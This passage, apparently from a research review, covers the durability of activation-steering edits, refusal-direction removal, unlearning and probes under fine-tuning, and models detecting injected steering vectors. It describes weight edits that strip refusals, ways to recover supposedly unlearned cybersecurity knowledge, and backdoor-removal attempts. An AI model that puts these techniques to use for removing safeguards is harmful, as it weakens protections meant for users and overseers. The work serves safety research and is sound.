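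Guan and colleagues' test did not show whether a probe would still work after changes to the model it reads. Cao and colleagues' probes still worked after supervised fine-tuning when they read the end of the request, which is encouraging for monitoring. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the probes were weaker to begin with and kept a median of 84% of their separation in the model versions with weakened refusals.

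The eight models had different kinds of safety training, which Cao and colleagues didn't compare. Their results show that trained refusals are often fragile, but not whether the effects of RLHF last longer than those of DPO or ordinary fine-tuning on refusals.

### Steering edits under further training

Glass, Tucker and colleagues tested whether steering survives fine-tuning in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (August 2026). They folded steering edits into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained the models further. One edit suppressed refusals and the other made brief answers even briefer.

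The refusal edit projects the refusal direction out of the matrices that write to the residual stream. People already use this edit widely. According to Harabor and colleagues, more than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their refusal direction. The brevity edit strengthens a direction $\mathbf{d}$ instead of removing it:

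$$W \leftarrow W + a\,\mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^\top W$$

With $a = 0.5$, the matrix's output along $\mathbf{d}$ becomes 1.5 times as large. The edit can only scale an existing component, so it can't introduce a behaviour the model lacks.

The researchers then updated all the weights of each edited model using either supervised fine-tuning or RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 instructions and answers from the OpenOrca dataset. They estimated that about 0.1% of the answers, or some 260, were refusals. RLHF used PPO with a reward model that gives low scores to harmful answers.

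To measure how much of an edit's effect survived, they calculated a preservation score:

$$P = \frac{B_{\text{original}} - B_{\text{retrained}}}{B_{\text{original}} - B_{\text{edited}}}$$

Here $B$ is either the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts or the average length of 300 answers that were supposed to be very brief. A score of 1 means that the whole effect survived, and 0 means that the model went back to its original behaviour. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97% of the harmful prompts originally, 8% after the edit and 63% after supervised fine-tuning. Its score is therefore

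$$P = \frac{0.97 - 0.63}{0.97 - 0.08} = \frac{0.34}{0.89} \approx 0.38$$

so the edit kept 38% of its effect. These are the scores for all five models:

| | Refusal edit, after supervised fine-tuning | Refusal edit, after RLHF | Brevity edit, after supervised fine-tuning | Brevity edit, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 100% | 118% | 109% |
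| Llama 3 8B | 56% | 101% | 122% | 102% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15% | 98% | 29% | 113% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −4% | 89% | −3% | 96% |
| Mean | 31% | 98% | 73% | 103% |

RLHF appeared to disrupt steering less than supervised fine-tuning did, but Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods because the runs used different data and settings. For example, supervised fine-tuning ran for 1,024 steps, while RLHF ran for about 420 at a tenth of the learning rate.

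Glass and colleagues think that an edit fades when the new training data work against it. OpenOrca contains refusals but little that specifically discourages brief answers, which would explain why the refusal edit weakened more. This can't be the whole explanation, since the brevity edit also lost its effect in SOLAR and most of its effect in Qwen. Qwen's answers were already so short that the loss was only about 10 tokens. A better test would vary the number of refusals in the training data and hold everything else fixed.

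The preservation score also slightly understates the refusal edit's effect, because it compares the retrained model with the original one, and supervised fine-tuning changed the unedited models too. Fine-tuning raised the unedited SOLAR's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, but the edited SOLAR reached only 62%, so the edit still had some effect despite its score of −4%. Averaged over the five models, the gap in refusal rates between unedited and edited versions fell from 84 percentage points before fine-tuning to 33 after it, so about 39% of the gap remained.

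The researchers expected that if a behaviour came back, training might simply have reversed the edit. They checked how strongly the edited matrices wrote along the steering direction before the edit, after it and after retraining:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}^\top W_{\text{retrained}}\rVert - \lVert \mathbf{d}^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{d}^\top W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert \mathbf{d}^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}$$

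On average, retraining restored 0.4% of what the edit had changed, and never more than 2%. It changed the weights about three times as much along the steering direction as along a random one, but this change was almost at right angles to what the edit had removed, so it didn't restore the old pattern.

The refusals must therefore have returned through a different mechanism. Someone who inspected only the weights would find the edit nearly intact, even though the model mostly refuses again. Glass and colleagues didn't identify the new mechanism. They suspect that the old direction no longer controls refusal in these models, which would mean that steering along it again wouldn't work, but they haven't tested this.

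The study includes no models that learned brevity or compliance through training alone, so it does not compare steering with training on outputs. Its refusal result can be read as evidence that safety training is durable. The edit suppressed refusals that earlier training had instilled, and later data containing a few hundred refusals brought much of the behaviour back. Cao and colleagues, however, saw trained refusals fade after further training on other data. In both studies, the content of the later data seems to have mattered a great deal, and developers who release open models cannot control what data others use to train them further.

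All of these tests used single prompts and full fine-tuning. LoRA is more common in practice, and Glass and colleagues expect it to leave the edit in the weights intact too, but they didn't test it.

### Does a change to representations go deeper?

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of fine-tuning by an attacker. It still calls unlearning promising because the approach works directly against a model's representations of dangerous knowledge. Supporters of representation engineering sometimes argue that a change to a model's internals should be harder to undo than a change to what it writes. Unlearning is a demanding test of that argument because it aims to remove knowledge, not just stop the model from expressing it.

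Unlearning methods don't all target representations, though. The best-known one that does is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *Unlearning Inspired By Representation Engineering* contrasts with the usual practice of training on a model's outputs. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \underbrace{\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2}_{\text{hazardous text}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2}_{\text{ordinary text}}$$

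where $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets how far to push along it. On hazardous text, the activations move towards a meaningless vector. On ordinary text, they stay where they were.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) targets the text instead. It is DPO without the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

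Training lowers this loss by making the hazardous answer $y_l$ less likely. Gradient ascent is a cruder method with the same kind of target. It runs ordinary training backwards so that the model becomes worse at predicting hazardous text.

RMU is less thorough than its target suggests. An informal 2024 investigation, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found that RMU mostly works by flooding the residual stream with "junk" when the text is hazardous, which makes the model incoherent. A simple intervention that removed the junk mostly restored coherence.

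Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 study for Anthropic found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide knowledge, and it examined how the hiding works. According to 凤凰网's Chinese article *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the fullest press account of their figures, they tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. Of the 23 models, 14 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

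The methods hid the knowledge in two ways. In some models, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the computation that follows. The methods that look most successful on the letter test tend to work this way. Other models seem to reach the right answer in their middle layers and then suppress it near the end. Gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR all produce this second pattern. They increase the activity of neurons that respond to every kind of text, by 3 to 50 times in most cases and by hundreds of times with TAR.

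Small changes undid at least part of the concealment. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers projected out a single direction, the overall shift that unlearning had caused on cybersecurity questions. This raised the share of correct answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. If those percentages refer to the same questions as before, these models started below half and were not among the 14, so that count is probably too low.

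These findings suggest that a method's training target affects where it obstructs the model's use of knowledge, but not whether it removes that knowledge. RMU targets representations and disrupts the computation on hazardous text, while gradient ascent and NPO target the output and block the answer late in the computation. This comparison is only suggestive because it draws on two separate investigations and a handful of methods, but it does not support the idea that a loss on activations removes knowledge that a loss on text would only hide.

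Other tests support this. In 2024, as 凤凰网 recounts, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about others that couldn't be inferred from them. Accuracy on these recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* warns that some tests are easier to pass. Unlearning looked more reliable on made-up facts that researchers had taught a model by fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining, though the comparison used only one dataset of made-up facts.

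Unlearning can fail on unfamiliar inputs as well as under further training. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, found that rewording questions or prompting the model strategically could make forgotten facts resurface without any change to the weights. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests, which is the worst case rather than an average.

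Hidden knowledge is a bigger problem in open models, because anyone can run the fine-tuning that brings it back.

### Do models notice steering and resist it?

Steering could also lose its effect if models learned to recognise an added vector and correct for it, as *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicted. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested part of this prediction on seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They added a vector for a concept such as "London" about two thirds of the way through the network, then asked the model whether anything had been injected and what it was.

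Without special training, the models reported an injection in only 0% to 8.1% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The worst, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the models reported an injection when there was no vector.

The trained models had learned to recognise a particular family of vectors rather than interference in general. Gemma 2 9B detected vectors made by subtracting averages, the kind used in training, about 90% of the time, and did similarly well on others that pointed in nearly the same direction. It detected vectors from principal component analysis 1% of the time. Detection also rose with vector strength, from almost nothing at half strength to 94% at double strength.

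Detecting the steering vector didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards specific wrong answers to factual questions. In every case, the version trained to detect steering gave the wrong answer more often than the original. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma and from 24.2% to 28.6% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Part of this increase is less alarming than it looks, because the trained models stayed fluent under strong steering and so had more chances to give the targeted wrong answer. The original models often wrote nonsense instead, which doesn't count as the targeted answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent.

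The training also had a side effect relevant to Cao and colleagues' results. Without steering, Qwen 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it, even though half of the training data was ordinary instructions and the rest only taught the model to report injected concepts.

So there is little sign yet that steering fails because models detect it. But the experiment is a weak test of this, because the researchers rewarded the models for reporting a vector and never for answering correctly in spite of one. Models rewarded for answering correctly might well learn to do so. The more immediate problem is for evaluators who use steering to stop a model from suspecting a test. If detection is this easy to teach, they can't assume that the model won't notice the steering.

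### Starting again with a new model

A steering vector is specific to the network it was extracted from. A vector from a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers can't be added to a model that uses 5,120. Even when the widths match, two separately trained models generally represent the same concept along different directions. A developer who switches models therefore has to extract the vector again, search for a new layer and strength, and repeat the tests for side effects.

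Repeating the same method doesn't guarantee a steering vector that works. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors using vectors built from six questions that Anthropic had used successfully in a probe for detecting backdoors. These vectors worked no better than random ones. Vectors built from the backdoor's trigger did better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger.

A fine-tuned version of the same model is an intermediate case, because the old vector still fits and may still mean roughly the same thing. Cao and colleagues checked how well the usual refusal direction, computed just before the answer begins, still separated harmful from harmless requests. In versions with weakened refusals, it kept a median of 43% of its separation, while a direction computed the same way at the end of the request kept all of it. Fitting a new probe just before the answer recovered some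 of the loss, but not all. These tests cover reading, not steering, but they suggest that a refusal vector is among the first things a developer should recompute after an update.

Glass and colleagues recommend that developers who have the choice steer the model at run time rather than building the edit into its weights, because they can then recompute the vector after each round of fine-tuning. Only those who run the model have this option.

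A new model requires either computing a new vector or repeating the training on outputs, but the contrasting prompts and the preference data can be reused. Computing the vector is usually much quicker than running DPO again, though finding a good setting and testing for safety add to the time.
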